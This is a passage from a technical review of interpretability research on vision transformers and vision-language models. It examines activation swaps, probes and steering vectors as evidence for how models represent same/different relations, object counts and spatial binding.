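swap:      h_new = h_b + ((h_s - h_b) · u) u
addition:  h_new = h_b + d
```

Suppose matching pairs are at +2 on the axis and other pairs are at −2. A swap from "same" to "different" moves the position from +2 to −2, a value that real images produce. Adding a vector of length 6 in the negative direction moves it from +2 to −4, which no image produces.

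Suppose the relation is also stored elsewhere, so that the answer changes only if the position on this axis falls below −3. The addition then changes the answer, but the swap doesn't. The addition shows that pushing the activity far enough in this direction has the same effect as changing the relation. It doesn't show that the network uses the ordinary difference between "same" and "different" along this direction. The length of the added vector is also somewhat arbitrary, because it comes from the probe's weights and not from the network's activity.

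*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) draws a similar inference in a vision-language model. The paper adds a vector for a relation to the model's hidden state and treats an improvement in accuracy as evidence that the vector encodes the relation.

A swap would be a useful next step in CLIP. The base image could have two matching pairs, and the source image two non-matching pairs made of new objects. The answer to both images is "same" because the two pairs in each image share a relation. Copying only the first pair's relation from the source into the base should change the answer to "different", which neither image produces on its own.

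Geiger and colleagues made swaps of this kind in their small network, which takes four random vectors instead of an image. With 16 neurons per layer, perfect agreement in the first layer required eight coordinates for each relation, while one coordinate gave 88%. By the third layer, agreement was close to 50%. A single direction in the first layer therefore captured most but not all of the relation, and the same might be true of CLIP.

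### Comparing colours that don't exist

If a network's comparison is abstract, it should work for any two values. The network would answer "same" if both objects had the same vector in their colour subspace, even if that vector corresponded to no colour.

Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly in the two-object task, using the shape and colour subspaces that DAS had found. For example, they took an image of two objects that differed only in colour and gave both the same invented colour vector, which should change the answer to "same". They also gave two identical objects different invented vectors, which should change the answer to "different".

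| Invented vector | How they made it | Success in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Sum of the vectors of two real objects | Best |
| Interpolated | Average of the vectors of two real objects | Moderate |
| Sampled | Each coordinate drawn separately from the range of real values | Limited |
| Random | Each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution | None |

All the methods did best in layers 2 and 3. Lepori and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat abstract" because it doesn't rely on memorised objects but fails for arbitrary vectors.

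The gap between sums and averages needs explaining because a sum is twice the average, so the two vectors point in the same direction. Distance may account for it. If real colour vectors vary independently around a common mean, two averages are typically about 0.7 times as far apart as two real colours, and two sums are about 1.4 times as far apart. Sums would then be easier to recognise as different. This can't explain success in changing "different" to "same", where both objects receive identical vectors, so separate scores for the two kinds of change would help test the explanation.

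Sampled vectors have realistic values in each coordinate, but they lose how the coordinates vary together. Their failure suggests that the comparison works only near the combinations of values that real colours produce. In the network with small patches, Lepori and colleagues also put one sampled vector into all four patches of an object, whereas they built sums and averages separately for each patch. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the failure, because a CLIP network whose patches hold a whole object gave broadly similar results.

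That network was also right on 95.8% of two-object images with entirely new shapes and colours, and on 90.5% of such images in the match-to-sample task. This fits the results for sums and averages. The early layers may turn a new colour into something like a mixture of familiar ones, which the later layers can compare. A network doesn't need a fully abstract comparison to handle new objects like these.

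The limit probably comes more from training than from neural networks in general. Geiger and colleagues trained their small network on random vectors, and it made no errors on vectors it had never seen.

### Training a network to compare relations

Lepori and colleagues also tried to build the missing structure into networks trained from scratch, using only 32 of the 256 objects. They added two losses to the ordinary one:

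- The separation loss trains probes at layer 3 to read shape from one half of each object token and colour from the other half. Its gradient also changes the network.
- The attention-stage loss rewards a fixed random selection of heads for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7, and between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

In the two-object task, either loss was enough to raise accuracy on new images from 76.5% to about 94%. The match-to-sample task needed both:

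| Added loss | Training images | New images, familiar objects | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separation | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention stages | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

When trained with the attention loss alone, the network learned some of its training images but did not generalise to new ones, so it seems to have memorised them.

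Lepori and colleagues then removed parts of the combined loss. Accuracy on new images fell to 50.1% without the separation loss and to 49.9% without the reward for attention within pairs. It was 87.7% without the reward for attention within objects and 83.2% without the reward for attention between pairs. The full combination reached 91.4% in this breakdown instead of 94.1%, so differences of a few points mean little.

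The result shows that the network can learn the two-stage procedure from 6,400 images if the training pushes it to do so. But the losses also supply the shape and colour of each object and the patches it covers. Ordinary training doesn't provide this information, so some of the gain may come from the extra supervision.

The 77.4% accuracy on unseen combinations shows that the comparison is far from general. If the pairs are a random sample, comparing colours alone would give about 94% on these images, so the network can't even be comparing colours reliably when they appear on unfamiliar shapes. Repeating the direction experiment on this network would show whether it represents "same" the way CLIP seems to.

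### Match-to-sample in vision-language models

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a harder choice. The model sees two sample images with a nonsense label, such as "XXX", and must choose which of two other images is also an XXX. Both samples might show objects in the order small, large, small. One candidate repeats this pattern with new objects, and the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

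Comparing the four images' internal vectors at each layer showed that in Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the samples were closer to the candidate with familiar objects in early layers and closer to the one with the same pattern in later layers. The switch happened about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. It never happened in the 0.8B model, which chose at chance. This resembles the order that Lepori and colleagues found, with objects first and relations later.

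Minegishi and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible in Gemma-4-26B by swapping the positions of the two candidates and copying one head's output at a time between the runs. When they set the three strongest heads to zero, the model chose the matching pattern in 50% of 60 direct answers, down from 100%. It still reached 100% when it reasoned step by step before answering.

However, both runs contain the same samples and the same relation, and only the position of the right answer changes, so these heads may carry "the answer is A" rather than the pattern itself. The strongest one is in layer 28 of 30, where one would expect to find the answer. Zeroing the heads also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, more than zeroing random heads did. This suggests that they do more than choose between A and B, but the evidence is weak because most random heads do very little.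 Copying between trials with different patterns would test the relation more directly.

### "Left of", "larger" and "inside"

Most of the evidence on other relations in vision encoders comes from probes. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) studied "left of" in ten CLIP-type encoders. On photographs of two objects, a linear probe read which object was on the left from the final image vector with 65% to 94% accuracy. But when the test was whether a caption better fitted a photograph or its mirror image, the effect of the caption was at chance for every encoder. Even after a search of a million captions for wording that would work, nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance. The vector contains the information about which object is on the left, but CLIP's comparison with text doesn't use it.

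Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found a different problem with cut-out objects on a plain background. The final vector showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine encoders it didn't show which object was on which side. The patch tokens still contained this information. They located each object by averaging the positions of patches, weighted by how well they matched its name, and then compared the two locations. This identified the right arrangement out of four in 81% to 99% of cases.

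Here the experimenters' formula makes the comparison, so the result shows that the patches encode where each object is. It doesn't show that the encoder has a variable for "left of", whereas the direction experiment does suggest a variable for "same".

Vision networks can encode this information without language training. *Sophon* (2026) reports that linear probes read direction with about 85% accuracy from the middle layers of both DINOv2, which was trained without captions, and SigLIP, which was trained with them.

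Some causal evidence comes from a much smaller model. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) trained a CLIP-style model on images of only 16 patches, and the model reached 98% on unseen pairs of objects. Its position embeddings create a horizontal gradient in attention that distinguishes left from right. Removing the gradient weakens this distinction, according to *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026).

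No study seems to have used swaps to test "larger" or "inside" in a vision encoder. CLIP may encode little about relative size. *CIVET* (2025) tested whether CLIP could tell if one object was smaller than, larger than or the same size as another. CLIP was biased towards "same", so its F1 scores for "smaller" and "larger" were at most 17%.

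## Counting objects in a vision transformer

No single patch of an image shows how many objects the image contains, so a network that counts has to combine information from many patches. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang traced this process through a vision transformer with activation swaps, which they compared with linear probes on the same kinds of tokens.

They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image contained one to ten black objects, which were either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three in a row, so every patch was completely black or empty. The dataset had 100 images for each count, a quarter of them reserved for testing, and the network got every image right. It can't have just counted black patches, because a rectangle fills three patches but counts as one object.

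The obvious concept model has one variable per location and adds them up:

```
object_i = 1 if there is an object at location i, else 0
count    = object_1 + object_2 + ... + object_n
```

The natural alignment pairs each object variable with the patches at its location, and the count with the CLS token.

### Six swaps between two images

One image shows a square A and a rectangle B, and the other shows only A, in the same place. Huang and Chang copied tokens between the network's runs on the two images, one layer at a time, and measured the difference between its raw scores for "2" and "1".

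| Swap | Base image | Copied from the other image | Predicted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B's patches | 2 | 2, but only in early layers |
| 2 | A and B | The empty patches in B's place | 1 | 1, but only in early layers |
| 3 | A | A's patches | 1 | 2 in middle layers |
| 4 | A and B | A's patches | 2 | 1 in middle layers |
| 5 | A | CLS token | 2 | 2, but only in the last layers |
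| 6 | A and B | CLS token | 1 | 1, but only in the last layers |

Swaps 1 and 2 add or remove an object, so the sum should change by one. In swaps 3 and 4, A is present in both images, so the swap replaces a 1 with a 1 and the answer should stay the same. Swaps 5 and 6 set the count directly.

The successes in the table are weak evidence for the sum. Before the first attention block, the two runs differ only in B's patches, so swaps 1 and 2 turn one image into the other and can't fail. Swaps 5 and 6 can't fail at the end of the network, because the CLS token is the classifier's only input. Their failure in earlier layers may only mean that the CLS token is the wrong site there.

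Swaps 3 and 4 do contradict the model, which has no arrow from one object to another. In the middle layers, A's patches must contain information that depends on whether B is in the image, and the network uses that information.

### What the probes could read

From each image, Huang and Chang took the CLS token, one random object patch, and one random background patch. As probes, they trained linear classifiers to predict the total count from each kind of token.

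| Token | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Hard to read, but swaps change the answer | Over 90% readable, but swaps do nothing |
| CLS token | About 90% readable, but swaps do nothing | Readable, and swaps change the answer |

In three of the four cells, a probe gives the wrong idea of what the network uses. The object patches in the last layers are the easiest to explain, since they still contain the count but the network has already passed on what it needs from them. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation for the CLS token in the middle layers is that a swap replaces only what the token has gathered so far, and attention then adds information from the base image's patches that can outweigh the copied count.

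The mismatch for object patches in the middle layers may be partly an artefact of the comparison. The probe had to predict which of ten counts was correct, while the six swaps only had to move the answer between 1 and 2. The probe also had 7,680 weights to fit from only 750 training images. A probe that often confuses 7 with 8 could still separate 1 from 2 perfectly, so it would help to know its accuracy on the counts used in the swaps.

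Probes can also succeed too easily on drawings this simple. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe can reach over 99% accuracy on simple counting images before a model has processed them at all. That objection doesn't apply here, because each probe read only one token and accuracy in the early layers was low.

### Three and four objects

With only two objects, a swap that carries over the source's whole count looks the same as one that adds a single object, so Huang and Chang tried larger images. In the table, R is a rectangle and S is a square. Every copied object goes to the place it had in the source, and layers are numbered from 0.

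| Source | Base | Copied | Sum predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, S, S | R | R | 1 | 2 at layers 7–8 |
| R, S, S | R | R and one S | 2 | 2 |
| R, S, S | S, S | Both S | 2 | 3 at layers 6–9 |
| R, S, S, S | R | R | 1 | 2 at layers 6–8, then 1 |
| R, S, S, S | R | R and one S | 2 | 3 at layers 6–7, 2 at layer 8, then 1 |
| R, S, S, S | R | R and two S | 3 | Never 4 |

Huang and Chang conclude that the count information in the middle layers is inaccurate, because most of these swaps restore only part of the source's count. But the sum doesn't predict full restoration in any of these cases. In four rows the answer is one higher than the sum, and in the other two it is compatible with the sum. The copied patches carry information about more than their own object, but they apparently don't fully determine the answer.

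A revised concept model could give every location its own estimate of the total:

```
estimate_i = object_1 + object_2 + ... + object_n
count      = weighted average of all the estimates, rounded
```

On an ordinary image all the estimates agree, so this model gives the same answers as the sum, and only a swap can tell them apart. Suppose a square has a weight of 2, a rectangle 0.5, and the rest of the image 1. Copying the rectangle from the three-object image into the image with only a rectangle then gives

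```
(0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 1.5 = 1.67, which rounds to 2
```

The same weights reproduce the strongest effect in every other row, as well as swaps 3 and 4. This is only an illustration, since the two weights were chosen after the fact to fit eight rounded results. It's also odd that a rectangle would weigh less than a square. Huang and Chang describe copying "the rectangle token", so they may have copied only one of the rectangle's three patches, which would help explain its lower weight.

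A new experiment could test the revised model. If the source has nine objects and the base has only one square, copying that square should give (2 × 9 + 1) / 3, or about 6, which is the correct count for neither image, whereas the sum predicts 1. As a control, one could copy A between two images that each contain one other object, but in different places. The answer should remain 2. If it changed, A's patches would hold something other than an estimate of the total.

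Some independent evidence suggests that background patches hold counts too. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, copied patches from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's run on one image into a simple test image and asked the model for the number of objects. The model gave the original image's count an average probability of 0.42 to 0.48 when they copied object patches and 0.44 to 0.61 when they copied background patches, depending on the size of the original image.

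Hasani and colleagues propose a different way of combining the counts. In their model, successive objects seem to carry a running count (1, 2, 3 and so on), and the answer follows the highest value present. The ViT can't work this way. If it did, one of the four objects in the last rows of the table would carry a 4. It can't be the rectangle, which gave only 2 when copied alone. It can't be a square either, because copying the rectangle with that square and another would then have given 4.

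### What twenty pairs leave open

Huang and Chang say that the pattern held across 20 pairs of images, all tested on one trained network, but they don't give a success rate. Even if all 20 pairs had fit the pattern, it could still fail in up to about 14% of cases, at the 95% confidence level.

They also copied whole tokens, which contain much more than a count, and reported differences in raw scores instead of interchange intervention accuracy. A natural next step would be to use DAS to search for a count subspace in the middle-layer object patches, training on some counts and testing on others.

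Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this kind of search on networks that process sequences instead of images. The networks saw up to 20 tokens and had to produce the same number of response tokens. Using DAS, they found a single count variable in the recurrent networks, which rose as the networks read the tokens and fell as they produced the response. Two-layer transformers instead recomputed the count at each step by giving each earlier token a value of 1 or −1 and adding these up. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer without enough attention layers can't carry a cumulative count forward and has to recompute it.

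Depth may matter for images as well, because the simple sum fits one shallow vision transformer. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a two-layer image encoder to count black stones on a Go board, with each stone matching one patch. When they hid the encoder's tokens for k black stones from the rest of the model, the answer fell by exactly k almost every time for k up to 4, and in about three quarters of cases for k = 5. If every token had held an estimate of the total, hiding a few should have changed the answer much less. Patches in a twelve-layer model have far more opportunity to exchange such estimates, but the two models also differ in their training and in how they produce an answer.

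Pang and colleagues also found a large gap between what a probe could recover and what the model used. They trained a probe to detect a black stone in a patch and added up its outputs over the board. The total was correct for up to 120 stones, while the model's own answers were always wrong above 49, the highest number in its training images. Because the researchers did the adding, the probe shows only that the encoder represents the stones separately.

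### The handover in vision-language models

Vision-language models show a similar change of site, with the last prompt token in place of the CLS token. Che and colleagues used 100 pairs of dot images with different numbers of dots but the same layout. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, copying all the image tokens before layer 15 usually transferred the source image's count. In later layers the image tokens had much less influence and the last prompt token had more, with its greatest effect at layer 23. Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Getting to the Point*, swapped all the image tokens in four fine-tuned models, using 5,184 pairs. Swaps in the early and middle layers almost always changed the model's answer for the base image, while swaps in the last layers almost never did. In their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change came around layers 18 to 22.

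Both experiments used simple drawings. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead tested pictures that conflict with what a model has learned, such as an ostrich with three legs. Each of the 197 pairs consisted of a normal image and an edited one, with the same question for both. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones.

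The intervention copied the final prompt token's state from the edited image's run into the normal image's run, at each of the 36 layers in turn. The measured effect was how much this raised the raw score of the edited count relative to that of the familiar count.

| Where the swap was made (layers count from 0) | Average shift | Share of the final shift |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 | 22% |
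| In layer 27, after attention | 0.227 | 75% |
| After layer 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| After the last layer | 0.301 | 100% |

Swaps had little effect through the middle layers, and the shift began around layers 21 to 23. The jump at layer 27 came from attention, which suggests that this layer brings information about the edit to the final token. Copying a state into its own run changed nothing, as expected. The two images in each pair were the same size, so the tokens lined up exactly. Another check used unrelated images with the same question, topic and counts, but it covered only 12 pairs.

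The last row is an upper bound, because this token's final state determines the answer, so a swap there reproduces the edited image's normal output. Even this effect is small. A shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by about 1.35, and the swap would produce the right count for only the 6 edited images that the model already answered correctly. A concept model in which the answer is the number of legs in the picture would therefore have an interchange intervention accuracy of about 3% at the best possible site. The experiment mainly shows where the image weakly influences an answer that the model's expectations usually determine.

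Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on the final prompt token. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. They conclude that visual evidence is available well before it affects the output. This result resembles the one for the CLS token in the ViT, and the same caution applies. A failed swap at the final token doesn't show that the image has no influence in that layer, because the normal image's tokens stay in place and later attention can bring back the familiar count. The results for image tokens suggest that the image does have an influence there.

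Amplifying information that a probe finds can also affect the model's answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes for the true count in four vision-language models. They then added a vector pointing from the model's wrong count towards the right one to the final prompt token. This improved accuracy on all four sets of drawings, while random vectors reduced it.

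The comparison favours the probe's direction, because the experimenters used the right answer to choose it. When the model's answer is already right, their formula gives no direction, whereas a random vector can still make the answer wrong. The added vectors were also large. For a token with 4,096 numbers, the strongest setting adds a vector about as long as the token's own vector. As with the "same" direction in CLIP, a swap between two images would be stronger evidence.

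## Binding objects to positions in vision-language models

To name the colour of the square to the left of the green one, a model has to connect each colour with a place, which researchers call binding. It can count the squares without doing this. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding information as information about which objects are present, as opposed to which features. An image of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red circle, so a list of features can't distinguish them. Two objects may share every feature except their location, which makes location a natural label for an object.

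### Two ways to find a colour

Suppose an image shows a red, a green and a blue square in a row, and the question is which colour lies to the left of the green square. The model produces its answer, "red", from the last token of the prompt, so the information it needs must reach that token. Two concept models describe how:

```
colour model:   colour = colour of the square on the queried side
                answer = colour

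index model:    index  = place of that square in the row (1, 2 or 3)
                answer = colour of the square at that place
```

In the colour model, the colour itself travels to the last token. In the index model, the last token first receives a pointer to a place and then uses it to look up the colour. Both models are right on every image, but they disagree about some swaps:

| | Squares | Question | Index | Answer |
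|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | red, green, blue | left of green | 1 | red |
| Source | brown, grey, black | right of grey | 3 | black |

If we copy the last token's state from the source into the base, the colour model predicts "black", while the index model predicts "blue", the colour of the third square in the base. If the state doesn't affect the answer, the answer stays "red".

This swap can't distinguish the index model from a third concept model, in which the last token might carry the direction "to the right", which the network then applies to the base's green square. This also gives "blue", because the reference square is always in the middle. Images with four squares would distinguish the two models. Suppose the base question is about the square left of the third one, and the source question is about the square right of the second one. Copying the index would then select the base's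 third square, while copying the direction would select its fourth.

### Swaps at the last token

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made this swap in five models: Qwen2-VL-7B and 2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. They used rows and columns of three coloured squares, coloured shapes or small pictures of objects, as well as composite photographs. For each setting they collected 100 pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly (50 for Pixtral, which makes more mistakes). Their score is the average probability of the predicted answer, a graded version of interchange intervention accuracy.

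The results for Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, show three phases:

| Layers | Answer in the example | What the swap transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | red | nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | blue | the place |
| 23–27 | black | the colour |

The other models go through the same phases in their late layers. For example, the place transfers at layers 18–21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and at layers 22–25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

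The results at layers 20–22 contradict the colour model, which can't produce "blue" at any stage. The results in the last phase fit both models, because the last token's final state determines the answer under either one. The first phase shows only that the index hasn't reached the last token yet, though it may already exist elsewhere.

A row of three squares may favor the index, though, because the question always refers to the middle square and the right answer is therefore always at one end. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine language models retrieve paired items from a text, such as who owns which object. Retrieval by position worked well for items near the beginning or end but was unreliable in the middle, where the models also relied on the items' content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that vision-language models use content-based retrieval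 more than the corresponding language models do. A concept model with only an index would therefore probably do worse on a row of nine squares than on a row of three.

### Heads that compute and use the index

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) had already found such an index, which they call a position ID, in Qwen2-VL-7B. In a longer 2026 version, with Bengio as an additional author, they study seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families and look for the attention heads responsible.

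The main task contains no direction words. The model might see an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, with a prompt that mentions the orange triangle and breaks off after "and a". It should continue with "purple". Assouel and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from a source run into this run:

| Type of head | Change in the source image | Tokens swapped | Predicted answer | Layers in Qwen2-VL |
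|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | the triangles trade places | the words for the orange triangle | "orange" | 12–16 |
| ID selection | the triangles trade places | last token | "orange" | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | the purple triangle is pink | last token | "pink" | 20–27 |

The swap for ID selection is the most informative. In the source image, the purple triangle is on the left, so the last token should hold the index for "left". In the base image, that index points to the orange triangle, so after the swap the model should repeat "orange". The right answer for both images is "purple", so a swap that copied the colour or had no effect would produce "purple" instead. The swap for ID retrieval intervenes one step earlier, making the model represent the orange triangle as being on the right. The model then treats the left-hand triangle as the one still missing from the description.

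Each head's score is the average shift in logits towards the predicted answer that the swap causes over 50 pairs, so a head can rank first without ever changing an answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the largest effect of a single ID retrieval head was only about 0.16, compared with about 3.5 for feature retrieval. The evidence from individual heads is therefore much weaker for ID retrieval, the earliest stage.

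Editing many heads together had much larger effects. Using rendered scenes with two coloured animals, Assouel and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs for "left" and for "right", then subtracted one average and added the other. All seven models then named the predicted animal's colour in more than 79% of cases, for each of the three types of head. They tried many edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

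In another experiment, they took the average index for each place from the description task and added it while the model answered questions such as which colour is directly above a given object. Accuracy improved in all five models that had room for improvement. The description task has no "above" or "left" for the heads to encode, so this result favours the index model over the direction model. However, the added index belonged to the correct object, so it gave the model the location of the answer.

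Assouel and colleagues also measured Qwen2.5-VL-32B's counting accuracy after setting some of its 2,560 heads to zero. Accuracy fell to 0% without the 250 highest-scoring heads, but was close to 70% without the 500 lowest-scoring ones. This fits the idea that the model uses indices to go through the objects, though removing the most influential tenth of its heads might disable it for many other tasks too.

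The layers involved can depend on whether the text and the question are in the same language. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, gave a LLaVA-OneVision model an image of two objects and a text that assigned an item to each. Exchanging the two objects' internal states reduced the right answer's log-probability most at about layer 15 when the languages matched. When they differed, the largest drop was smaller and came at about layer 20. This measure doesn't show whether the model switched to the other object's item.

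### Swapping a square or its whole strip

The image tokens are the obvious place to look for the source of the last token's index. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the squares' tokens, just after the vision encoder, to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The probes were almost perfect on new images. On the white background, they labelled the tokens above and below the left-hand square as "left", so their predictions formed vertical strips. When the squares were in a column, the strips were horizontal.

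To test whether the model uses this information, they needed a swap that changes the order without changing the colours:

```
base:      red    green   blue
source:    blue   green   red
```

The red square on the right of the source image replaces the one on the left of the base image, and the source's blue square replaces the base's. Each position keeps its colour, but the red square on the left now carries whatever the vision encoder stored about being on the right. If the model relies on this information, the colour it gives as "to the left of green" should change from red to blue.

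Copying only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer at any layer. Copying the squares with their background strips changed the answer to blue in Qwen2-VL-7B, whether the swap was in the vision encoder's output or in the language model's layers up to about layer 23. The result also held with realistic backgrounds. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it held for squares along a diagonal when the strips were diagonal.

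Qwen2-VL-7B represents these images as 12 × 12 tokens. Each square covers 2 × 2 tokens, and each strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full height of the image, swapping them replaces 96 of the 144 tokens, while swapping only the squares replaces 8. The smaller swap might fail just because the unchanged tokens outnumber the changed ones. Swapping the strips without the squares would show whether the squares' own tokens contribute anything, and varying the height of the strips would show how much background must be included for the swap to work.

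It's also unclear whether the background records the order of the squares or only its own coordinates. Gemma adds a position vector to each patch at the start, and its strips appear before any attention layer, so coordinates alone can produce them. Qwen2-VL adds position information through attention, and its strips form over the first five to ten layers.

Cui and colleagues separated order from coordinates by shifting the row. For illustration, suppose the image has five places:

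```
base:      –      –      red    green   blue
source:    blue   green  red    –       –
```

The question asks for the rightmost square, which is blue in the base. The swap gives the base's red and blue squares, with their strips, the states they have in the source, and leaves green alone:

| Square in the base | Coordinate it now carries | Order it now carries |
|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | third |
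| green | 4 | second |
| blue | 1 | first |

A model that compares coordinates should answer "green", and one that uses the order should answer "red". Both answers received substantial probability, so the vision encoder's output seems to carry information about both coordinates and order. However, swapping this output didn't change Gemma's answer for columns of squares.

The failure of the object swap is hard to reconcile with the earlier work. Assouel and colleagues edited only the objects' own tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B. They asked for the colour of a given shape and exchanged two objects' indices in the keys, the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head reads from. The model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases when they edited layers 21–28, and far less often for earlier layers. In the longer version, they report that a similar edit works in six models and conclude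 that each object's own patches store its index.

The difference may come from the question. A question about a shape requires the model to find one object and read its colour, whereas "left of green" requires it to compare places, and the background could help with that. The difference may also come from the edits, since one adds an average difference to the keys in several layers and the other replaces whole vectors from one layer on. Testing both edits on the same images and questions would show which matters.

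### Two sources of order

A language model also receives its image tokens in a fixed sequence, so it could work out their order without the vision encoder. To test how well it does this, Cui and colleagues removed the order information from the vision encoder's output. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. The table shows accuracy before and after this change. Guessing among the three items gives 33%.

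| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Most models lost a lot of accuracy but stayed above chance. However, the drop doesn't reflect only the loss of order. A model that recognised all three objects and guessed their order would get 33%, so the 19% for Qwen2-VL-2B suggests that the replacement caused other damage. But the removal may also be incomplete, because background tokens from an empty image presumably still carry their own coordinates, at least in Gemma.

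In a clearer test, with the order removed, they again copied only the squares' tokens from the reversed image. Copying them at the input can't change the answer, because the red square now has the same tokens in both runs. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the swap changed the answer only between about layers 11 and 20. So by about layer 11 the language model had added its own order to the squares' tokens, and by about layer 20 this order had reached the last token. In the test with shifted rows, the order was almost purely relative. That fits the results of Assouel and colleagues, who placed a 2 × 2 group of objects in different corners of a 3 × 3 grid. In the Qwen models, the index depended on an object's place in the group rather than in the grid, although the difference was less clear in LLaVA.

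Cui and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of order and the language model a backup. Two of their models need a closer look:

- In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips in the vision encoder's final output did nothing, but swapping them from layer 1 of the language model onwards changed the answer. This model also feeds intermediate results from the vision encoder directly into the language model's early layers, so the order probably enters there.
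- In Pixtral, the strip swap worked only at layers 8–17, the same layers at which the object swap worked after the order had been removed. Pixtral's language model apparently builds the order itself. This may be why the model answers only 55% to 63% of the questions about drawings correctly.

So the vision encoder seems to be the main source in four of the five models.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reaches a similar conclusion without copying any activations. The experiment mirrors the horizontal position code that the vision encoder assigns to the patches, while leaving every pixel in place. On left-right questions about photographs, this edit gave the same answer as flipping the image in 84.3% to 93.2% of cases across Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B. Mirroring the position numbers that the language model assigns to the image tokens changed at most 2.8%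 of the answers.

Because there are only two possible answers, any disturbance can look like a successful flip. Shifting the position code by half the image also reversed most answers. Random rearrangements of the code are a better comparison. They changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often when they happened to reverse the order of the two objects than when they preserved it. The order in the vision encoder's position code therefore affects the answer, but some answers changed only because the intervention disrupted the model.

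### Correcting mistakes on photographs

Ordinary photographs rarely come in pairs suited to such swaps, so Cui and colleagues ran a different experiment on photographs from the COCO dataset. They asked the model, for example, whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

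They trained probes to recognise left, right, above and below from the tokens of objects in photographs that the model had answered correctly. They then returned to the failures and added the probes' directions to every image token:

```
new token = token + α × probe direction
```

The strength α ranged from 1 to 15. The table shows the share of failures corrected, with random directions as a control. For the last two rows, I combine horizontal and vertical questions.

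| Choice of strength | Directions | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each item | Order | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| | Random | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| One for all items | Order | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| | Random | 7.7% | 13.1% |
| Chosen on other failures | Order | 24% (15 of 62) | 35% (18 of 52) |
| | Random | 11% (7 of 62) | 17% (9 of 52) |

The figures of 40.2% and 54.5% are upper bounds. They count a failure as corrected if any of the strengths produced the right answer, and someone using the model wouldn't know which strength to pick. The random directions were scored the same way, so the comparison with them is still fair.

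For the held-out check, Cui and colleagues chose the strength on about 70% of the failures and measured the result on the rest. The order directions still corrected about twice as many failures as the random ones, but the test sets are small. For horizontal questions in Gemma, the order directions corrected 9 of 41 failures and the random ones corrected 7.

These numbers also leave out the correct answers that the edit makes wrong. When Cui and colleagues applied the edit at a fixed strength of 6 to all 440 items, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the edit corrected 22.6% of its failures but broke 18.5% of its correct answers. The larger Qwen models made too few mistakes for a useful test. Qwen2-VL-7B, the model in the main swap experiments, had 11 failures. The order directions corrected three of them, and the random directions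 corrected none.

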